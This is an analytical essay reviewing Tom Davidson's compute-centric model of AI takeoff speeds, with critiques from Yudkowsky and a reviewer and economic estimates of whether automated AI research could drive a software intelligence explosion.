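Two other measures of takeoff give similar answers. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median time for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20% a year is 2.4 years. The time for AI to go from doubling humanity's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten is 2.1 years. Counting only tasks in software and chip research gives a longer takeoff, with a median of 4.3 years. Where AI research is easy to automate, AI can automate 20% of research tasks earlier, when it is still giving little help.

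In Davidson's model, the median doubling time ten years before full automation is 2.9 years for software and 21 years for world output. Two years before, the doubling times are 1.2 and 2.4 years, and one year before, they are 0.2 and 0.7 years. Davidson thought the predicted output growth was too fast, because the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it can do the work.

Lowering the median training requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP brings full automation forward by about ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. Full automation comes sooner because developers have less compute to accumulate. Takeoff is shorter because the lower requirement rules out the widest gaps between the compute needed for partial and full automation, and because AGI arrives while developers can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run.

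### Why 2043 instead of 2053

For the same distribution of training requirements, Bio Anchors gives a median date of 2053, ten years later than Davidson's main run. The largest cause of the difference is that, in Davidson's model, AI below human level speeds up the research and economic growth behind the next training run. Davidson puts this effect at about six years.

Larger training budgets account for about two more. Cotra assumed that once spending on the largest training run reached roughly $200 billion, it would grow by only 3% a year. Davidson assumes that it keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches 1% of world output, a ceiling that most of his simulations never reach.

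Letting developers make up for a smaller training run with longer thinking time brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

The three effects add up to more than ten years. They are estimates for central scenarios, not for the median of 10,000 draws, and other parts of the model make the date later. For example, computation per dollar in Davidson's model at first doubles about every three years, whereas Cotra assumed two and a half.

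In Davidson's central scenarios, the shift is larger when AGI is harder to build. If AGI requires 1e33 FLOP and the gap is 3 OOMs, the date moves from 2043 to 2038. With 1e36 FLOP and 4 OOMs it moves from 2050 to 2044, and with 1e39 FLOP and 6 OOMs it moves from 2062 to 2050. (He lists the last shift as 8 years, but those dates are 12 years apart, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The comparison slightly understates the shift because his dates are for replacing all human cognitive work, a higher bar than Cotra's transformative AI.

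### A slower takeoff can mean an earlier AGI

In this model, if the training requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but also makes AGI arrive sooner.

Suppose AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train. If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work takes 1e34 FLOP. If the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, it takes only 1e30, so it arrives when training runs are 10,000 times smaller. Investors then recognize AI's potential sooner, and AI helps with research for much more of the way to 1e36. The takeoff ends earlier, but it lasts longer because it starts much earlier.

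With a narrow gap, AI is of little use until just before it can do everything. Progress until then depends almost entirely on people, so AGI comes later and with less warning. Davidson points out that this makes his labels confusing, since a narrow gap is an aggressive assumption about takeoff speed but a conservative one about AI timelines.

Across the random draws, however, early AGI usually comes with a fast takeoff, because the training requirement varies between draws and a low requirement leads to both. Whether a faster takeoff suggests earlier or later AGI therefore depends on the reason for expecting it. Someone who thinks AGI is easy to build should expect it soon, with a fast takeoff. Someone who agrees with Davidson about the training requirement but thinks partial automation is impractical should also expect a fast takeoff, but at a later date.

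The trade-off also made Davidson more confident that AGI would arrive by 2060. Even if AGI takes an enormous amount of compute, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably speeds up chip design might take far less, and either could drive the progress needed to reach AGI. For AGI to arrive after 2060, he thought, the training requirement would probably have to be high and the gap narrow. He allowed for other causes of delay, such as poor returns to research, or AI that is valuable in the economy but doesn't help improve AI.

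### Which inputs matter most

To find out what the length of takeoff depends on, Davidson moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. He ranked the most important as follows:

1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel. Ten researchers working for ten years usually get further than a hundred working for one, and this input sets how much further.
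4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate software and chip research than the rest of the economy.
6. How far the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the research it is helping with.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The two most influential inputs are among those with the weakest evidence. Lowering the median training requirement to 1e31 moves the date by as much as all Davidson's changes to Cotra's model combined. Anyone who rejects the biological comparisons behind that requirement therefore has reason to reject the 2043 date, even if the economics are sound.

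Most of the other inputs concern how much progress a large amount of AI labour would produce. Growth in human spending, the returns to chip research and the threshold for wake-up are not on the list, although Davidson spent many pages estimating them.

The ranking is only a rough guide. An input can rank high because the simulation is sensitive to it or because Davidson gave it a wide range. Changing one input at a time also misses effects that appear only when several change together. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial".

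### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson reached his own probabilities by adjusting the simulation's results by eye for things the model leaves out. He described those probabilities as "still massively in flux".

| Percentile | Simulation, all cognitive tasks | Davidson, all cognitive tasks | Simulation, AI research tasks | Davidson, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
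| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years | 9.6 years | 12 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 14.6 years | 25 years |

Davidson made two adjustments that nearly cancel at the median. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a large gap. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general, because laboratories need time to deploy new AI, people whose tasks have been automated need time to move to other tasks, and somebody has to do tedious jobs such as collecting training data.

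In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson very loosely derives his probability of about 6% for a large jump near human level. AI Impacts had examined 38 technological trends and found substantial jumps in 20 of them, or about half. Because the group had gone looking for jumps, Davidson divided by four, to about 12%. He divided by four again, to 3%, because jumps seem less likely in something as broad as general intelligence, recent AI progress had been continuous, and a jump need not come just before AGI. He then doubled the result to 6% because of an argument by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, about the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Each factor is a guess, and dividing by two instead of four each time would give about 25%.

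Davidson's estimates allow for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down. If developers held back a system for more than six months because they feared a catastrophe, takeoff could last longer than he estimates.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expects superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slow down. He starts from the estimate that human effort alone already doubles the efficiency of AI software about once a year. The first AGIs would increase the mental work going into software research more than tenfold. They would also need no sleep and might think much faster than people, so he expects the next doubling to take a month or less.

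That estimate of the current pace is much higher than the deliberately cautious one in Davidson's simulation. He says a faster rate in the simulation would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

After the first doubling, progress keeps accelerating if the AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives about a 65% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which this acceleration continues with no additional chips. His median guess is that it would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. At 2.5 orders of magnitude, the same hardware would produce about 300 times as much useful cognitive work.

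He still thinks the speed of the transition depends mainly on what happens before AGI. If AIs double their own output, they can do the same amount of research in half the time. But the next doubling will probably take more research, so it should take more than half as long as the last one, and progress after AGI would speed up gradually from one doubling to the next. The pace could change sharply at AGI itself. If output took a year to double just before AGI and a week just after, the pace would jump about fiftyfold.

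Superintelligence could take longer for several reasons. Software progress might already have become much harder, or researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that take months. If AGI needed less than about 1e28 FLOP to train, there might not be enough compute to run a large workforce of AGIs. Davidson expects superintelligence within a year even with these obstacles, partly because AI would already have been increasing the supply of chips. He gives no calculation for that case, so it is one of the less well supported claims in the report.

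### What the model leaves out

The approach assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. If AGI depends on a new kind of method that no amount of compute could replace, the training requirement and the gap mean little.

Davidson also leaves out data and the simulated environments where AI systems can practise. Takeoff would be slower than he predicts if these take a long time to build, and faster if developers can build them quickly. He notes that high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years the way chips and algorithms were.

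Delays in using AI postpone the help that early systems give to research, which makes AGI later and takeoff slower. But Davidson expects shorter delays inside AI laboratories and chip companies, which face fewer regulations and fewer distrustful customers. Delays could also shorten the warning period between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI that could kill everyone. He expects this period to be many years shorter than the model implies, and the dangerous system could even come first.

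The model can give a date for AI that could automate 30% of research, but it cannot directly predict when AI will have dangerous abilities such as understanding its own situation or deceiving people better than any human can. Davidson considers it plausible that such abilities go together with the ones he measures.

He also gives the strongest arguments he knows on each side. For a faster takeoff, he cites evidence from human brain size and a simpler model that ranks AI on a single scale of ability and predicts a takeoff of only six months to two years. He objects that this model ignores AI's tendency to overtake people at some tasks long before others. For a slower takeoff, he cites AI Impacts' finding that programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, which would make it surprising for AI to cross the human range in most valuable work within ten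 years.

Davidson suggests several explanations for the slow progress in games. The programs often relied on older methods that improved more slowly than machine learning, investment grew less, and AI was not helping to build its successors. His model is also about paid work, and paid professionals span a much narrower range of ability than all players, including amateurs. He leaves the question open and calls it a very important topic for further research.

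## Are the assumptions about the compute needed for AGI sound?

Davidson's results depend most on his guesses about how much compute it takes to train AGI and how much less it takes to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work. He took the first guess from Cotra and raised it tenfold, so any flaw in how Bio Anchors estimates that compute carries over to his model.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

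Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody should estimate the compute needed for AGI this way. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with people who had made such estimates.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and he predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that figure. They matched it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Some years later, someone on the internet estimated that all the brains in evolutionary history had performed about 1e43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's report as making the same mistake with a third quantity, the compute needed to train a network the size of a brain.

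Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed, and the third is almost entirely unknown. He says we can't infer the third from biology, because evolution built brains by methods unlike any engineer's. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know so little about how brains and AI systems use it.

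He thinks Cotra's wide range of dates doesn't help, because averaging several estimates of an irrelevant quantity gives another irrelevant quantity. He also cites Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's remark that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years from now. A 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits it exactly. This match is a reason to be suspicious of the forecast, but it doesn't identify an error in the calculation, and Davidson's forecast of 2043 was only twenty years away when he published it.

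The more technical part of the argument concerns algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years. Run backwards, Yudkowsky says, this implies that the methods of 2006, before deep learning, could reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. He finds this incredible, because researchers then had no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results. The team that won the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 small models together because training one big one would not have worked. (Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy answers that its model fits the past very well. He leaves its explanation blank, saying that he can't predict what it would be.)

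This objection applies to Davidson's figure of 1e36 FLOP, which assumes that the algorithms of 2020 would have kept improving with more compute over about twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky suspected they would not, and guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one might expect from a GPT-4. If so, no amount of compute would be enough. The framework allows for that possibility, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes, but it cannot give a date in that case.

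Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks Cotra's dates are too late. His imaginary opponents object that if her route to AGI might not work at all, her forecast is no upper bound, and they ask how he can know which way it errs. He grants that the objection has some merit. He holds that we can learn very little about the date from her estimate, and he expects AGI sooner for a separate reason, which is that researchers are always looking for methods that need less compute and thirty years is long enough to find some. *Biological Anchors* mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

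His argument therefore suggests shorter timelines. It gives no figure for takeoff, but a new method could arrive suddenly, and he advises people without inside knowledge to plan for two years of warning or less.

### The defence, and the record since

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Bio Anchors. It estimates when developers could afford to reach transformative AI by training a giant network with current methods, without assuming that they will do it that way. This estimate helps to bound the date, and a better method would only bring the date forward.

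Treating the compute requirement as an upper bound works better for Cotra than for Davidson, who puts it at the centre of a distribution and calculates a median from it. If 1e36 FLOP is an upper bound, then his median of 2043 is closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess. His three-year takeoff is then something like an upper bound too, since a lower requirement also shortens takeoff in his model.

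Another defence of biological anchoring is that every alternative is worse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* made this case, while agreeing that the argument was kind of crazy in absolute terms. Another asked whether relying heavily on a crazy argument is a mistake even if it is the best one available. Yudkowsky would prefer people to say that they don't know, but he admitted in the 2021 dialogue that anyone who makes plans is implicitly betting on some dates over others. A funder choosing between a ten-year training programme for researchers and a project that pays off in two years needs some estimate of timelines, even if it is a poor one.

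In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the kind of paradigm shift he took Yudkowsky to be predicting had not happened by 2026, and that performance had kept improving mostly predictably with compute. The one break in trend since Cotra's report came around 2024, when developers found ways to let models use more compute while answering, and the length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster. By 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours.

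That looks like evidence against the guess that the GPT design would level off around GPT-4. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Yudkowsky was talking about that exact design and 2021 training methods, and the newer systems also depend on longer thinking. Alexander gives him credit for the direction of his forecast. Either deep learning would succeed early, or somebody would find something better in the decades before 2050, and both would make AGI earlier than Cotra expected.

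Alexander also finds that the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Using only the anchor for a human-sized brain trained on tasks that take hours to days gives almost the same answer as the full mixture. He can't tell whether this was good method or luck. I think the record is decent support for measuring progress in effective compute, at least over the range developers have covered so far.

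 It is much weaker support for 1e36 FLOP in particular, because nobody has yet trained AGI at that level or any other.

### Kokotajlo's 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's January post, accepted Cotra's method but not her numbers. As he remembers it, he went through her spreadsheet, changed each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030, some twenty years before hers.

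Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. In the exchange that followed *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked why, if biological anchoring could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then hunted for parameters they liked. Kokotajlo said he had done the reverse, thinking about the parameters first and getting the date from them. He was recalling this years later, so his account can't settle the matter.

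Two people who get different dates from one model may simply disagree about its inputs, rather than having started from a date, and they can use the model to see which disagreement matters. Kokotajlo's best guess for the training requirement in Davidson's model is 3e29 FLOP, more than three million times lower than Davidson's. He also guesses that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work would take only 2 orders of magnitude less, about 3e27 FLOP, which is roughly 1,000 times the largest training run Davidson knew of. At the pace Epoch had measured, about one order of magnitude a year, developers would get there by about 2026. Yudkowsky said a forecaster with a sound model should be able to make near-term predictions of this sort.

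Still, his complaint is reasonable while the inputs are this uncertain. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years, or by finding its earliest surprising prediction, perhaps for 2027. The reviewer admitted that the first test is weak, since Davidson had probably chosen some parameters to fit those years.

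A lower requirement like Kokotajlo's shortens both timelines and takeoff.

### Can one scale measure every algorithm?

Davidson multiplies physical compute by a single number for the quality of algorithms. The reviewer thought this understates how much good algorithms help, because their advantage can grow with the size of the training run.

The evidence comes from a comparison of transformers, the design behind the GPT models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Both make fewer errors as training compute grows, but transformers improve faster. The reducible part of the error falls as compute to the power of −0.197 for transformers and −0.167 for LSTMs. The two designs do equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP, which we can call C₀. Above that point, an LSTM matches a transformer trained with compute C only if its own compute is

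C₀ × (C / C₀)^1.18

where 1.18 is the ratio of the two exponents. Going from runs of 1e24 FLOP to runs of 1e36 therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by (10^12)^0.18, or about 150. The reviewer thought it reasonable to expect an advance of this size every five to ten years. Three of them before AGI would mean that Davidson had underestimated algorithms by a factor of several million.

This would bring AGI forward a long way and shorten takeoff somewhat. One such advance would reduce a gap of 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.4. The calculation's weakness is that it takes a curve fitted to one change of design and extends it over twelve orders of magnitude. But it implies that algorithms should improve faster on harder tasks, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that later research found differences of about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

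The same reviewer worried about tricks that change what a model is doing, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer compared this change to moving from snap judgment to deliberate thought, and would not have been shocked if another such trick had led to AGI within a few years. Davidson's allowance for longer thinking time covers part of this worry, but not the possibility of an unforeseen trick that makes the thinking itself much better.

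### Is the gap really four orders of magnitude?

The reviewer's most serious criticism of the gap points towards a slower takeoff. Much of Davidson's evidence concerns how performance varies within one kind of task, such as the difference between a weak and a strong Go player. The reviewer thought this was the wrong comparison, because the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others. AI had already passed the best people in some fields and had barely started in others.

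The reviewer pictured paid mental work as a landscape, where area is the value of a kind of work and height is how hard it is for AI compared with people. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest points. Language benchmarks alone span about 4 orders of magnitude, and learning by trial and error in simulated worlds may add 4 more, so the full range could exceed 8. Davidson averaged figures like these with much smaller ones based on brain size. The reviewer regarded them all as lower bounds, and if they are, Davidson should have taken the largest instead of averaging.

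That is correct if they are lower bounds on the same quantity. But Davidson's takeoff begins once AI can do a fifth of the work, so the range it covers excludes the easiest fifth and must be smaller than the full range. The extra 4 orders of magnitude also count only if some valuable work needs that kind of training. Davidson himself had noticed that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of about the same size.

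Davidson also thinks takeoff could be slow because some tasks may be much harder to automate than others. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then without coming close to automating the rest. AI has similar advantages in tasks where training data is plentiful, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, or where mistakes do little harm.

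If nothing else changes, a wider gap in Davidson's model also makes AGI arrive earlier, by roughly three years for every two years it adds to takeoff. But if the gap is wide because AI is hard to fit into real work, AI labour would probably also be a poorer substitute for human labour in research, and firms might not pay for systems that think for a long time. With a gap of 7 orders of magnitude, a ρ of −1.25 instead of −0.5, and no benefit from longer thinking, the model gives a longer takeoff and a later AGI.

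Raising the model's compute estimate for the hardest tasks can also lower its estimate for the easiest ones. This happens because the model derives the compute for every level of automation from two inputs, the AGI requirement and the gap. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20%. They would raise the requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7. The compute for 20% stays at 1e32, as it should, but the compute for the first 5% falls from about 4e30 to 3e29, although nothing about those tasks has changed. Investors in the model then wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years sooner. Changing the code to keep the compute for the easy tasks fixed removes this effect and lengthens takeoff in that case from 8.6 years to 11.

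The reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come much earlier and go much faster than Davidson predicted, because of tricks his model can't represent. If no such trick turned up, the reviewer thought takeoff might be slower than predicted, because the gap Davidson assumed was probably too small.

### The chance of a sudden jump

The strongest precedent for a jump in ability is the step from apes to humans. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs about ten times as much training compute. Davidson considers it possible that chimpanzees couldn't do even a fifth of cognitive tasks, however well evolution had prepared them. If so, a tenfold increase in training compute might take AI from doing few cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

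A common answer is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for engineering, whereas developers train AI to be useful at every stage, so AI should have less untapped ability. Davidson considered the reply that direct selection would not have prevented a jump. If evolution had been selecting for speed all along, it would have produced cheetahs and falcons, but humans, who run slowly, would still have gone on to build much faster cars and rockets.

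He gave the argument some weight, guessing that such evidence is two or three times as likely in a world where a new technique can suddenly improve AI by orders of magnitude. He had three reasons for not giving it more. Nobody has seen evolution work that way, it would be a single example even if they had, and AI research is a long series of separate design decisions, whereas evolution is one continuous process of selection. The draft's reviewer added that apes and humans share a similar kind of brain, so a larger one might improve at everything together. AI is built differently and is more likely to overtake people in one field at a time.

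Davidson's 6% probability of a large jump covers only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. With progress at about one order of magnitude a year, a jump worth five years could take AI across his whole gap without counting toward the 6%. The chance of a jump big enough to make takeoff sudden must therefore be higher than 6%. Such a jump would also make AGI arrive sooner if it came before ordinary progress had reached the same point.

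### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The bottleneck may be data rather than compute. If AI quickly takes over the easier tasks but developers lack good data for the harder ones, revenue could stop growing, investors could lose patience, and spending could fall. AGI would then arrive late after a long takeoff, even though it needs only a moderate amount of compute.

Davidson struggled to make his model produce a takeoff of more than ten years with a training requirement below about 1e38 FLOP. That result can't rule out the story above, because the model doesn't account for data or for investors retreating. His more general argument against very long takeoffs can't rule it out either. It shows that AGI would have to be very hard to build for takeoff to take that long, but the difficulty could lie in data instead of compute.

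A shortage of data would delay AGI but would not necessarily slow takeoff. If developers suddenly found a solution, such as a way for AI to generate its own practice problems, they would already have plenty of chips to use it on, and the remaining progress to AGI could be very quick.

Davidson's fixed list of tasks could also make his dates too early, because automation has usually created new kinds of work. If AI is bad at the new tasks, people would still have plenty of work even when a system could do everything on the 2020 list, and growth would be slower than he predicts. He suggests anyone worried about this should raise the training requirement to include the new tasks and assume unautomated work limits output more.

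The number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate, so users have to guess its length before entering the inputs. The error is small if takeoff lasts three years, because few new jobs would appear in that time. Over twenty years, though, the 2020 list could become badly out of date, so both AGI and the end of takeoff would come later than the model predicts.

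## Would bottlenecks stop AI from speeding up AI research?

In Davidson's simulation, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does contribute. Much of his case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on how useful AI would be as a researcher.

Since 2023, economists have mostly studied whether a software intelligence explosion is possible with no additional chips, which is an extreme version of the question. For an explosion to happen, each improvement in AI has to add more research than the next improvement requires, even though ideas get harder to find. AI labour also has to make up for any shortage of chips for experiments or of people for the tasks AI can't do.

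AI could fail either test and still shorten takeoff, because Davidson's takeoff requires only a few years of faster progress, not the self-sustaining acceleration that an explosion requires.

### Returns to research

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

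where A is the level of a technology, I is the research effort going into it and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology improves, and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The returns to research effort are

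r = λ / β

When effort and technology both grow steadily, r also equals the technology's growth rate divided by effort's growth rate. Davidson used essentially this ratio in 2023.

Once AI does the research, better software also means more researchers. An algorithm that halves the computation an AI needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

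growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

Suppose λ is 1 and software takes 12 months to double when AI takes over the research. Davidson's best guess for software in 2023 was an r of 1.25, which makes β 0.8. The growth rate then rises by about 15% with every doubling, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the eleventh 3. At an r of 0.8, the lowest value his simulations allowed, β is 1.25 and the growth rate falls by about 16% with every doubling. The second doubling then takes 14.3 months, the third 17 months and the eleventh more than five and a half years.

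Even in the second case, AI researchers would be useful. If they suddenly quadrupled the research effort in a field where software had been doubling every year, software would triple in about ten months before progress returned to its old pace. That boost could considerably shorten a takeoff that would otherwise last a few years.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r could well be high enough for an explosion. Davidson was by then at the research organisation Forethought. He and Houlden describe his more detailed follow-up model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have made further estimates. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the newest estimate and compares them all.

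| Source | What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
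| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The rows are also not fully independent, because two are based on computer vision and both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same set of earlier estimates.

Small differences in r matter a great deal. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over all of AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. (The 22 authors include Davidson and Eth, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) In the example above, where r is 1.25 and software initially doubles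 once a year, the same tenfold rise takes about seven years.

### Why r is hard to measure

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it is meaningful only if the research effort in the denominator caused the progress in the numerator. Erdil and colleagues tested this on US productivity, which has far more data than AI does. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. A more careful statistical model gave about 0.25.

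But the two series rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. The researchers couldn't rule out, at the usual standard of evidence, that λ was zero, which would mean research inputs had no effect on productivity. Anyone who is already sure that research drives productivity can still trust the ratio, but this dataset is weak evidence that it does.

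It is also unclear whose effort to count. For a chess program, the input could be the people working on the best chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Dividing by that group's faster growth rate gives a lower r.

Experimental compute is the omission that matters most for AI. Laboratories bought more chips for experiments in the same years that they hired more researchers. If the chips produced some of the progress, an estimate that credits all of it to researchers overstates what automated researchers could do with no new chips.

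Tadepalli's estimate of r has a related problem. It divides how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance, about 2.5 times a year, by how fast research staff has grown, about 2.4 times a year. The first figure pools estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The most relevant estimate, 3.2 times a year, comes from falling prices of open-weight models on a test of graduate-level science questions. The lowest is about 1.1. Used alone, the most relevant estimate would put r at about 1.4, and the lowest would put it at about 0.1.

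The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help more as training runs get bigger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6. If most algorithmic progress is like this, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a less gloomy reading of the same evidence. Developers may have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they knew larger runs were coming, and they might find other kinds if the number of chips stopped growing.

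### Chips for experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is zero, research needs chips and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers don't help without extra chips. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Davidson's 2023 assumption about how easily one kind of work replaces another corresponds to a σ of about two-thirds.

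Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if labour grew 1,000-fold and experimental compute stayed fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

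| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

If σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling, which is a factor of four when σ is 0.67. A ceiling prevents an explosion, but research four times faster would still shorten a takeoff of several years. AI researchers would add nothing only if σ were close to zero. In Davidson's model, that would lengthen takeoff from five years towards 12, though probably not all the way, since AI could still help design chips and expand the economy.

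In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. If σ is 2, for example, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices should raise compute per employee by about 20%.

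They got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes.

They then tried assuming that a researcher needs experiments near the size of the largest models, not just computing power in general. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each FLOP got cheaper. When they measured compute in these near-frontier experiments, using the same companies and years, they estimated σ at −0.10, which gave nearly the opposite answer. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

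If σ is above 1, an explosion happens when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

An explosion is also hard to get in the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. Their condition is then that r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If compute accounts for a third of research, an r of 1.25 gives a product of only 0.83, and an explosion needs an r above 1.5. Among the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one for language models exceeds 1.5.

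Neither estimate of σ is strong. The staff figures don't separate researchers from everyone else, and some wages come from job advertisements. The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes, although that number is supposed to be one of the two inputs in the second model. They admit the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

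The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also less secure than it first appears. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make labour and compute complements. Since 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, this estimate doesn't settle which they are.

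Eth and Davidson reply that the compute needed for a given experiment could keep falling as software progresses, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Researchers could then run more tests, provided that small models are informative enough. But if they must test ideas on something close to the largest current model, the number of tests stays the same, because the same gains in efficiency also make that model bigger.

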